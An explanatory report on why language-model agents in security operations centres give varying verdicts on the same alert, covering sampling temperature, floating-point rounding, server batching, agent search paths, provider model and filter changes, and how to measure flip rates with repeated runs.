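# Non-determinism in generative models and the difficulty of explaining their alerts to security analysts

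## Security alerts, language models and what an explanation has to do

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and handles the alerts those systems produce. SOCs have begun to use generative models, mainly large language models, to raise alerts, investigate them and recommend what to do. The results can be difficult to answer for because generative models are often non-deterministic, which means that what looks to the user like the same input can produce different outputs. The reasons a language model gives for its answer may also differ from what produced the answer.

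### From a log entry to a decision

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides work in a SOC into three broad phases: detection, analysis and response. Detection starts with logs, in which computers, firewalls and applications record notable events such as logins and program starts. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these log entries in one place. As the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains, the SIEM then applies rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity to the entries, and analysts can search them in a query language. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert.

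Alerts first go through triage, usually by junior ("tier 1") analysts, who either close an alert as benign or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. The verdict is the label, such as benign or malicious, that a person or a model gives the alert. The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so if someone closes a real attack's alert by mistake, the attack continues. A needless escalation only wastes time, but analysts have little to spare. At full scale, they process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and hardly any are real break-ins.

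### An alert at 02:10

In an invented example, an alert is triggered when a laptop in the finance department starts PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows, at 02:10 with an encoded command, which looks like random letters and digits until it is decoded. The decoded command downloads a file. Attackers often do this, but this command is harmless. The IT department is carrying out an approved overnight software rollout, and the rollout tool uses PowerShell to fetch a file. The only record of the rollout is in the change register, the IT department's list of approved system changes, which the SIEM does not collect.

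Many detection rules for this behaviour use Sigma, which its maintainer, SigmaHQ, describes as an open format for describing log events. *Suspicious Execution of Powershell with Base64* (frack113, 2022) is a Sigma rule that selects events in which the program is PowerShell and the command line contains one of five strings, such as " -enc ". It then drops events in which the command line contains " -Encoding ", which is a different option, and events that a particular Microsoft configuration service started. Any remaining event triggers an alert.

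An analyst who wonders why this alert fired can read the rule and find " -enc " in the log entry, which is the complete explanation. The analyst can test this explanation by running the rule again on the stored entry, which gives the same match every time, and by deleting " -enc " from the command line, which removes the match. Splunk, a company that sells a SIEM, provides a similar search called *Malicious PowerShell Process*, along with a stored dataset that users can replay to check that the search still works.

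But the rule only explains why the alert fired, not whether the activity was malicious. According to Microsoft's *about_PowerShell_exe*, encoded commands have an ordinary purpose, which is to pass commands with complicated quotation marks or curly braces. The notes to Elastic's *Suspicious Windows Powershell Arguments*, a much longer rule from another SIEM vendor, list automated software deployment among the likely false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues call such cases benign triggers, meaning that the rule matches correctly but the activity is legitimate, which only local context can show. For the 02:10 alert, that context is one line in the change register.

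### Where language models come in

Elastic's notes, which carry a disclaimer that they were produced by generative AI and then reviewed, are one small example of how these models have entered security work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models, so the interviews are better evidence of where the models are used than of how common or how good they are.

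The practitioners were most comfortable with language tasks. They used models to summarise reports about new threats, to turn plain questions into SIEM queries, and to draft incident reports, which one SOC moved from a trial into daily production. They were more cautious about triage, where a majority wanted assistance rather than automation. Even so, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the handling of "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. About half imagined language models raising alerts directly from log data, but they doubted that it was feasible. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. (Generative detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something fits badly, are a separate family of tools.)

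The most ambitious use is the agent, a language model that chooses and runs tool calls, such as log searches, before it answers. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, each agent started with a single alert, searched a live SIEM, and decided whether to dismiss or escalate the alert, giving a written justification, which is the model's rationale. Given the 02:10 alert, an agent might decode the command, check what else the laptop did that night, and return "benign" with a paragraph of reasons. But the fact that decides this case is in the change register, which the agent can't read unless someone has connected it.

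### How a model writes its answer

A language model produces its verdict and its rationale in the same way, one small piece of text at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. From all the tokens so far, including any it has already written, the model computes a list of numbers that represents the context. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, fixed during training, and the model combines the two lists to give that token a raw score, called a logit.

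A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the version with temperature:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. A step called decoding then picks a token and adds it to the text. The model computes new logits from the longer text and repeats the process until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

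Temperature controls how much the choice of token depends on chance. Suppose that the next token is the verdict and that only two candidates matter: "benign", with a logit of 2, and "malicious", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, "benign" has a probability of 73%. At 2, this falls to 62%. At 0.2, the setting that Tsegai and colleagues used for most of their agents, it rises to 99.3%, so about seven runs in a thousand would still return "malicious". At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention a temperature of zero means always taking the token with the highest score. Other settings limit the candidates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p.

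A pseudo-random number generator supplies the randomness in a model's output. Hydari and Iqbal note that the output is fully determined once the generator's state, the model, its input, the decoding method and the numerical environment are fixed. Users of a commercial service rarely control all of these, and some can't even set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that the temperature, top-p and top-k settings have no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus. Even at a temperature of zero, small numerical differences on the provider's computers can change an answer.

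In practice, a verdict rarely depends on one random draw. An agent first writes search queries and intermediate reasoning, and every token becomes input for what follows. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. Most of the differences between these sequences don't matter, but some do. On one run, an agent investigating the 02:10 alert might search only the finance laptop and find a single odd download. On another, it might search every machine and find the same command on dozens of them, which could mean a rollout or a spreading attack. The two runs then have different evidence and may well reach different verdicts.

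### Three problems that are easy to confuse

People may distrust these systems because the output varies, because it is wrong, or because nobody knows what caused it. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two as separate concerns, distinguishing varying answers to identical inputs from fabricated information. All three problems often occur together in language models, but each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

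A process can give different results each time it runs and still be easy to explain. Suppose a SOC picks five closed alerts at random each night for a second look. Running the selection again gives a different five, but neither list is wrong, and anyone can read the few lines of code that select the alerts.

An output can also be wrong even when it is consistent and fully understood. Elastic's PowerShell rule ignores cases where the program that started PowerShell is in a Program Files folder, presumably because legitimate software is usually installed there. If an attacker's program runs from such a folder, the rule will miss it every time, and an analyst can see why by reading the rule.

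The unknown cause is the hardest of the three to notice, because nothing seems wrong. Suppose an agent's results repeat exactly, and it correctly labels the 02:10 alert benign every time. Its input might have included the entry from the change register, and the file might also have had "update" in its name. Either could have led to the verdict, and an analyst can't tell which from the verdict alone. If it was the file name, the agent will also label an attack benign when the attacker uses a similar name.

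The results of Tsegai and colleagues show why it matters to distinguish error from variation. They tested five ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Each design ran only once per alert, so this figure measures error, not how often the verdicts would change. One design tried to reduce variation by carrying out three separate investigations within each run and taking the majority verdict, but it still dismissed 54.2% of the attacks. Voting can even out chance differences between investigations, but it can't help when most of them make the same mistake. A common mistake here was to treat an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong.

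The cause of an error can be harder to find than its frequency. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. The manager thought this happened because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern of theft and the model had no information about the organisation's normal routines. This explanation is plausible, but nobody reports having tested it, for instance by adding the backup schedule to the input and running the model again.

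### Who needs the explanation

The right explanation depends on who is asking. An analyst with the 02:10 alert on screen has minutes to decide whether to close it, escalate it or cut the laptop off from the network. A useful explanation tells the analyst what the decoded command does, whether a rollout covers this laptop, and where to confirm it. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted a model's assessment of an incident to include reasons and sources they could check. Some doubted that this would be enough, because a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer and its citations are not always reliable.

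Albanese and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from treating a language model as a conventional tool. They see it as closer to an apprentice, so an analyst should weigh its suggestions and check its evidence. Human analysts, after all, are also inconsistent. This is reasonable advice for analysts if they actually do the checking, but a manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected that people would find that the tool works, skip a review because that is easier, and then "skip it again and again".

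It is a much weaker answer for an auditor, who may arrive six months later to find out whether the SOC was right to close the alert given the evidence it had at the time. The auditor can't question the apprentice. The model may give a different answer if asked again, and the provider may have replaced it by then. The auditor needs a record of the log entry, the versions of the rule and the model, and the agent's searches and their results, though an analyst at 02:10 would find most of this useless.

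People affected by a SOC's decisions need a justification rather than logits or search histories. Suppose the SOC had got the alert wrong and isolated the laptop, and its owner could not send out the morning's payments. The owner would need to know the grounds for the decision, whether they were good enough for such a drastic step, and who can put it right. The same goes for a client whose data an attacker has encrypted after a model dismissed the warning. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that such a client would not care about the technology: "They want accountability." The same person asked whether that would fall on the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor, but had no answer.

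The same explanation can satisfy one of these people but not another. If the agent's rationale for the 02:10 alert is "part of an approved software rollout", the analyst can find the entry in the change register and close the alert with some confidence. But an auditor who sees from the search history that the agent never had access to the register will conclude that the rationale was a lucky guess.

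## Why the same alert can get different answers

If a second run gives the 02:10 alert a different verdict, the cause may be inside a single call to the model or in the system around it. Hydari and Iqbal arrange the possible sources in layers, starting with the choice of each token and moving outwards through the provider's servers, the text that software assembles for the model, and the tools an agent uses. Someone diagnosing the problem can check the layers in roughly the same order.

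One way to narrow down the cause is to save the exact text the model received just before it gave its verdict, send it again 20 times, and count how often each verdict appears. If the verdicts differ, the cause is in the model call itself, through sampling, rounding or server load. If they all agree, the cause is more likely to be in the steps that produced the text, such as the agent's searches. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because 20 runs will usually miss a verdict that changes one time in a hundred.

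### Sampling

Sampling comes first because it is the only source that adds randomness on purpose. Suppose that the model has read the PowerShell alert and that its next token will be the verdict. "Benign" has a logit of 2.0, "malicious" has a logit of 1.8, and no other token matters. With two candidates, the softmax formula simplifies to

p(benign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.0 − 1.8) / T))

At a temperature of 1, a score gap of 0.2 in favor of "benign" gives it a probability of 0.55. At a temperature of 0.2, dividing by the temperature widens the gap to 1, and the probability rises to 0.73. At a temperature of zero, the probability is 1.

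In the earlier example, where the logits were 2 and 1, a temperature of 0.2 produced the less likely verdict in only 0.7% of runs. For this alert, the same temperature produces it in 27% of runs. A low temperature therefore makes clear decisions very stable but stabilizes close ones much less. Two independent runs on this alert would disagree about half the time at a temperature of 1, and still 39% of the time at 0.2.

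Hydari and Iqbal describe the random draw as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1, "benign" covers the range from 0 to 0.55 and "malicious" covers the rest. The pseudo-random number generator produces a number, say 0.60, and the software picks the token whose range contains it, which is "malicious". At a temperature of 0.2, "benign" covers the range from 0 to 0.73, so the same 0.60 picks "benign".

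The random number generator is an algorithm that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. To demonstrate this, Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Both copies sample at a temperature of 0.8, but they should write the same 40 tokens because they have the same seed. The match depends on using the random numbers in the same order. If one run writes an extra word before its verdict, every later token gets a different draw.

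Rerunning the saved input with a fixed seed or at a temperature of zero tests whether sampling caused the variation. If the variation disappears, it did. But a consistent verdict can still come from a close decision. In the PowerShell example, the model returns "benign" every time at a temperature of zero, so the analyst can't see that the split was 55 to 45.

### Rounding

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at a temperature of zero as only "mostly deterministic", although that setting should remove randomness. The remaining variation comes partly from how computers add numbers.

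Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. In that format, 1230 plus 23.4 is 1250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. The order of addition therefore matters:

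(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up each time. The shuffles produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

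Computing each logit takes a very large number of additions, and language models usually do them in low precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats: BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32. BF16 is a common choice for running models, but the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. One of the paper's examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

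A difference this small matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model answered the same question twice, always taking the most probable token. The answers matched until one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run chose "know" and the second chose "have", so each run predicted its later tokens from a different text.

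These percentages correspond to a logit gap of about 0.125 in one run and almost zero in the other. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could account for the change. Rounding can also change a verdict more easily when the logits are larger, even if the probabilities are the same. Logits of 22.0 and 21.8 give "benign" the same 0.55 probability as logits of 2.0 and 1.8, but the gap of 0.2 is less than two rounding steps around 22 and more than 25 just below 2.

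Rounding also affects runs that sample. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far token probabilities moved on several kinds of processor and at several batch sizes, and reports a negligible effect for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula explains this pattern. With two candidates, a small change d in the logit gap moves the probability p by about p(1 − p)d/T. At a temperature of T = 1, that is roughly a quarter of d when p is 0.55, but only a hundredth of d when p is 0.99. A verdict at 0.55 is close to the worst case, and it may change even with a fixed seed, because rounding can move the border between the two tokens past the random number that selects one. The effect was similar across the models tested, so switching models is unlikely to remove it.

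Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can reverse a near-tie. But a computer that always added them in the same order would make the same rounding errors every time, so something other than rounding must change the order.

### Server load

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. A common explanation for the changing order is that these calculations finish in an unpredictable sequence and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, and He quotes them before arguing that the explanation misses the main cause.

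Horace He multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in BF16, and the results were identical to the last bit, even though the GPU was running many threads in parallel. The order in which the threads' results are added depends on which thread finishes first only if the program uses an operation called an atomic add. According to He, the forward pass, which is the computation that turns a model's input into logits, typically contains none. Programmers have found other ways to divide the work that are almost as fast and always combine the results in a fixed order. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it therefore computes the same results.

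But a server rarely receives the same set of requests twice. To use its GPUs efficiently, it groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of a batch affects how the GPU divides up the additions. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine the partial totals. Adding 100 numbers one after another and adding them in five groups of 20 are both repeatable, but they round differently. The software may also switch to a different GPU instruction for small batches or process a long input in several pieces, and both can change the order of the additions.

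He calls the missing property batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. Without it, a server that is deterministic as a whole can still give a user different answers to the same request, because the other traffic changes and the user can't see or control it. A SOC that sends the 02:10 alert at night and again at ten in the morning will probably share the server with a different number of requests each time. Running its own model would not solve this by itself, because the SOC's own alerts would then fill the batches, and a burst of alerts during an attack would change their size.

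He then measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

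The best evidence for He's explanation is that all 1,000 texts were identical once He replaced the relevant GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which run more slowly. Since nothing else had to change, batch effects must have caused essentially all the variation in this set-up. However, the experiment used only one prompt and one model, and it counted different texts rather than different conclusions. For example, both continuations are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Similarly, eighty differently worded rationales for the 02:10 alert might all conclude that it is benign.

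Yuan and colleagues provide broader evidence that such differences can affect whether an answer is right. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, at a temperature of zero, on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems, compared with zero in FP32.

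The same model's answers to a larger set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in over 90% of cases in BF16, but in only 2.2% in FP32. Even in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy on that set was only about one point, so most of these differences cancelled out or didn't matter. The two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on the competition problems, which was less than the models that did. Long reasoning gives small errors more chances to change a word, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models are often almost tied. This is relevant to a SOC because investigating agents also produce long texts before a verdict. However, the tested models are far smaller than the ones most commercial services run, and the study didn't test security verdicts.

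These experiments fit He's account better than the explanation based on thread timing. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which change the order of addition in a repeatable way, but they did not vary thread timing. Their results also show that batch size is not the only cause, since probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two and differed between GPU types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that even He's batch-invariant routines can give different results on different types of GPU. If a provider sends one request to an older GPU and the next to a newer one, the answers may still differ.

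The server's operator can test directly whether load changes the answers by setting the temperature to zero and sending the same request repeatedly, first on its own and then among other traffic. A customer can only compare answers from quiet and busy hours, which is weak evidence at best.

### The path an agent takes

Two runs can diverge at many more points when the model works as an agent. For instance, the choice between searching one laptop and searching every machine may depend on one or two tokens in a query, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on the results of that search.

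Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Agentic Security*. Their product, Inspectra, uses agents to look for weaknesses in a customer's software. Two customers reran the same scan on unchanged code, with the same model version, and got a different number of findings. The paper attributes the difference to ordinary sampling and offers a simple bound on how often it should happen.

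Suppose a run involves L decisions, such as which search to run next, and let k be the largest chance, at any decision, that two runs that have agreed so far will agree again. Then the chance that they agree on all L decisions is at most k^L.

With k = 0.98 and L = 30, the bound is about 0.55. A k of 0.98 describes a decision where the model picks one option 99% of the time, because two runs both pick that option with probability 0.99 × 0.99 and the chance that both pick the alternative is negligible. So even if every step is this predictable, two 30-step investigations will take the same path little more than half the time. With 100 steps, the bound falls to about 0.13.

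The bound is useful only when applied to decisions that can vary. Its k comes from the most predictable decision, so if even one decision always has the same outcome, k is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The bound also depends on what counts as a decision. If every token of a rationale counts, L runs into the hundreds and exact repetition is almost impossible, but few SOCs need a rationale to repeat word for word.

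Noumi and colleagues conclude that removing decisions, for example by sorting files with fixed rules instead of a model, helps much more than lowering the temperature. The formula doesn't really show this. Halving the number of decisions from 30 to 15 raises the bound from 0.55 to 0.74, and so does halving the chance of a mismatch at each decision from 2% to 1%. A better reason for their advice is that the SOC can remove decisions itself, while many current models do not let users lower the temperature.

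Two runs can take different paths to the same verdict. One might decode the PowerShell command first and then look up the rollout, while the other does the reverse, and both would end at "benign" with the same evidence. Noumi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing results instead of paths, by dividing the number of findings that two runs share by the number of distinct findings across both. The equivalent for triage is to count how often the verdict changes. This requires experiments because the bound can't predict it.

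The agent's path also depends on more than sampling. A search may time out in one run and succeed in the next. If the timeout returns an empty result, the agent may take it as a sign that nothing is wrong, a mistake that Tsegai and colleagues found to be common. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets the model continue reasoning while a tool runs. With this feature on, a slow SIEM could change how much the model has written before the search result arrives.

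An analyst can find where two runs first differed by comparing their records step by step. If everything matches until the agent writes a different query, the difference arose in the model call. If both runs sent the same query but got different results, the data or the tool changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping the whole sequence of inputs, tool calls and results for this purpose, because the final answer often doesn't show where the variation began.

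### Inputs that only look the same

Sometimes the second run draws on different evidence. If an analyst re-runs the 02:10 alert at 09:00, the agent searches a SIEM with almost seven more hours of logs, and some entries from before 02:10 may also have arrived late. The logs may now show that the same command ran harmlessly on hundreds of laptops, or that one of the laptops that ran it has started sending data to an unknown address. Either finding could justify a different verdict, so the change may be an improvement rather than a fault.

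Background documents change too. Many systems use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant texts and adds them to the model's input. In *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity*, Garg (2025) draws on experience building such systems at the security company Averlon. Garg notes that security knowledge, such as lists of known exploits and severity scores, accumulates constantly, and advises teams to watch for drift in what their retrieval software returns. Garg also suggests retrieving past triage decisions as examples for similar new cases. But once the SOC has filed its verdict on the 02:10 alert, a second run might retrieve that verdict and copy it, in which case agreement between the two runs would not show that the model is reliable.

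Instructions are easier to keep fixed, but they may be in more places than people realise. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than OpenAI's earlier models to instructions in "skills" (files of reusable guidance) and in other files the model can read, and strongly recommends checking them. If a colleague adds "keep investigations short" to such a file, the agent may run fewer searches the next day, even though nobody changed the main prompt. The current time, the list of available tools and notes from earlier conversations can have a similar effect when the software automatically adds them to the input.

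A provider can replace a model while still accepting requests under its old name. On October 8, 2026, Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its release notes, but a SOC that missed the announcement would have had a new model judging its alerts without any change to its own code.

A provider can also change the filters around a model. Noumi and colleagues describe a component that wrote attack prompts for authorised security tests. It began refusing work it had done the week before because the provider had changed its safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests. A triage agent is a less obvious target for such filters than an attack-testing tool, but its inputs are full of attackers' commands, and a stricter filter might block some of those too.

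A refusal is visible, but some systems pass the refused request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers can choose to have requests that Claude Fable 5.2 declines sent to an older Claude model, which does not receive the first model's reasoning. If a filter then stops one run but not the next, two different models judge the same alert. The guide also notes that when customers move from Claude Opus 5.5, the default effort setting, which controls how deeply the model thinks, rises from "medium" to "high". A request that doesn't specify the effort still works, and the change shows up only in "different cost, latency, and results".

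### Which controls the providers offer

To diagnose why the same alert gets different answers, it would help to set the temperature and seed, fix the model version and see the token probabilities. The main providers allow less of this on their current models than many guides to reproducible output assume.

The temperature setting has largely disappeared from models that reason before answering. OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature and top-p from GPT-6 requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow "none", but some other models in the family do, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. A SOC that wants to set the temperature has to use one of those with reasoning turned off. Anthropic tells customers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2. According to the AWS page *Claude Fable 5*, temperature must be 1.0 or unset for that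 earlier version. If the model samples its verdicts at a temperature of 1, "benign" has a probability of 0.55, as in the first result of the PowerShell example.

Google's models differ in which sampling settings they support. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as outdated settings to remove, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the older model ignores custom values for them. But Neon, a database company that also passes requests on to AI models, lists temperature as supported for Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable Google model released in October 2026.

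Ignored settings are more dangerous than rejected ones because the request succeeds and the SOC sees no error. The SOC's records might then show a temperature of zero for every verdict even though the model was sampling all along. The SOC can check by sending the same input many times at zero and many times at a high temperature. If the answers vary as much at both temperatures, the setting probably does nothing.

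Seeds, where they are available, only partly solve the problem. Google Cloud promises a "best effort" to return the same response for the same seed but does not guarantee identical output. A seed cannot guarantee this because it fixes the random numbers but not the batch size or the type of GPU. Changing the model or another setting can also change the response.

Token probabilities would show directly whether a verdict was close. If the SOC could see that "benign" had 0.55 and "malicious" 0.45, it could send the alert to a person without running the model 20 times. But OpenAI's restriction on temperature also covers token probabilities, so GPT-6 Astra does not provide them. Even where they are available, they describe only the last step, so an agent that looked at the wrong laptop earlier may still give "benign" a probability of 0.99.

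To keep the model version fixed, Noumi and colleagues recommend choosing a snapshot with a date in its name instead of a general name that the provider can redirect. It isn't always obvious how to do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", which is also the model's general name. Even a dated name may not cover changes to the provider's filters and hardware, so Noumi and colleagues also suggest running a fixed set of test cases at the start of each job. If the results for several of these cases change on the same day, a change at the provider is a likely explanation.

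A SOC that runs its own model can control far more, including the version, seed, batch size and GPU. Other SOCs need their provider's cooperation for some of the tests below.

| Source of variation | Test that isolates it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat one saved input at temperature zero or with a fixed seed, and see whether the variation stops | The SOC if the model accepts these settings, otherwise the provider |
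| Rounding on different hardware | At temperature zero, run one saved input alone on each type and number of GPUs, then repeat in FP32 | Whoever runs the server |
| Server load | At temperature zero and on the same hardware, run one saved input alone, then among other requests | Whoever runs the server |
| The agent's path | Run the agent again with recorded search results and find the first step that differs | The SOC or the vendor that built the agent |
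| New or late log data | Send the same query again and compare the results with the saved ones | The SOC, by saving the results or fixing the time range and a cut-off for late entries |
| Changed instructions or retrieved documents | Compare the full text that the model received in each run | The SOC or the vendor that built the agent |
| A changed model or filter | Run a fixed set of saved inputs regularly, look for a shift on one date, and check the provider's release notes | The provider, though the SOC can choose a fixed version where one exists |

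## Measuring how often the answer changes

A SOC can test how far to rely on a single verdict by running the same alerts several times and measuring the flip rate, the share of alerts whose verdict changes between runs. The same system can look very stable or very unstable depending on which alerts the SOC chooses, how many times it runs them and what it counts as a change.

### Setting up a repeated-run test

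The SOC first freezes all of the model's input. For a single model call, it saves the complete text of the request. For an agent, it saves a static copy of the logs and fixes the instructions, background documents and model version. The SOC should also remove any earlier verdicts on the test alerts, because the agent might find and copy them.

The test should include the normal daily variation in server load, so it is better to spread the runs over a day or more than to send them all in one minute. Caching can also spoil the test, because a service that returns stored answers to repeated requests will look perfectly consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, used only open models they could run themselves, partly for this reason.

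The next step is to choose the alerts. A random sample of recent alerts shows how often verdicts change in ordinary work, but it may contain very few borderline ones. The SOC should add a second group made up of these, such as alerts that its analysts disagreed about and harmless alerts that look suspicious, like the 02:10 alert. It should report the two groups separately, because the borderline group will have a much higher flip rate than the SOC's work as a whole.

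Each run then needs three scores. The verdict score records whether the label changed, and it should count "uncertain" and failed runs as separate outcomes. The evidence score measures the overlap between the log entries that the runs cite, using the measure Noumi and colleagues suggest for findings. If one run cites entries A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 50%. The wording score matters least, since two differently worded rationales can give the same reasons. Combining the three scores would hide important cases in which the verdict is stable but the evidence overlap is zero. For example, two runs might both call the 02:10 alert benign, one because of the change register and the other because the file has "update" in its name.

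### How many runs are enough

Suppose that the model calls an alert malicious with probability p on each run and benign otherwise, and that the runs are independent. Two runs differ if the first verdict is malicious and the second benign, or the other way round. Each of these has a probability of p(1 − p), so the chance that two runs differ is

2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, this is 18%. It is highest at p = 0.5, where two runs differ half the time.

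If a model gives an alert one of two verdicts with probability p on each independent run, the chance that n runs all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 0.1, five runs all agree 59% of the time, so five matching answers are weak evidence that the verdict is stable.

The same reasoning gives a limit on what might remain hidden. If an alert comes back benign in all n runs, the chance of that happening was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the chance of a malicious verdict:

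p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n. For five runs, the shortcut gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

| Runs of one alert | Chance that all agree if p = 0.1 | Upper bound on the other verdict if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 78% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 3% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% |

These numbers apply to a single alert. A SOC can estimate the flip rate across all its alerts more precisely by running many alerts twice than by running a few alerts many times. If it runs 500 randomly chosen alerts twice and 50 verdicts change, the two-run flip rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. But two runs are too few to show which alerts are unstable, so it makes sense to use the remaining runs to repeat alerts in the borderline group many times.

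A flip rate means little without the number of runs and the counting rule. If each run has a 10% chance of departing from an alert's usual verdict, two runs will differ 18% of the time, and the chance of at least one change is 41% over five runs and 65% over ten. Published studies use the same name for several of these measures. *ALLMTS* (2026), which tests a medical triage system, counts a case as flipped if its urgency rating changes at any point in ten runs. By that rule, a comparison model with web search flipped on 13 of 50 cases (26%). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead uses the share of runs that depart from the most common answer, which gives a much lower number for the same behaviour.

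### What repeated runs have found in security work

Some verdicts change between runs even at a temperature of zero. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to check published agent skills for vulnerabilities. These skills can include code as well as guidance. The classification changed for 11 of 200 skills across three runs at a temperature of zero, and for 18 of 200 across three differently worded versions of the prompt.

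Seven skills were in both groups. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about one skill (200 × 11/200 × 18/200). The same borderline cases therefore seem to react to any small disturbance, as Liu and colleagues suggest. A SOC can look for borderline alerts with little effort by rewording the prompt slightly and seeing which verdicts change. In total, 22 of the 200 skills were unstable in at least one test. The real number is probably higher, because three runs reveal a case with p = 0.1 only 27% of the time.

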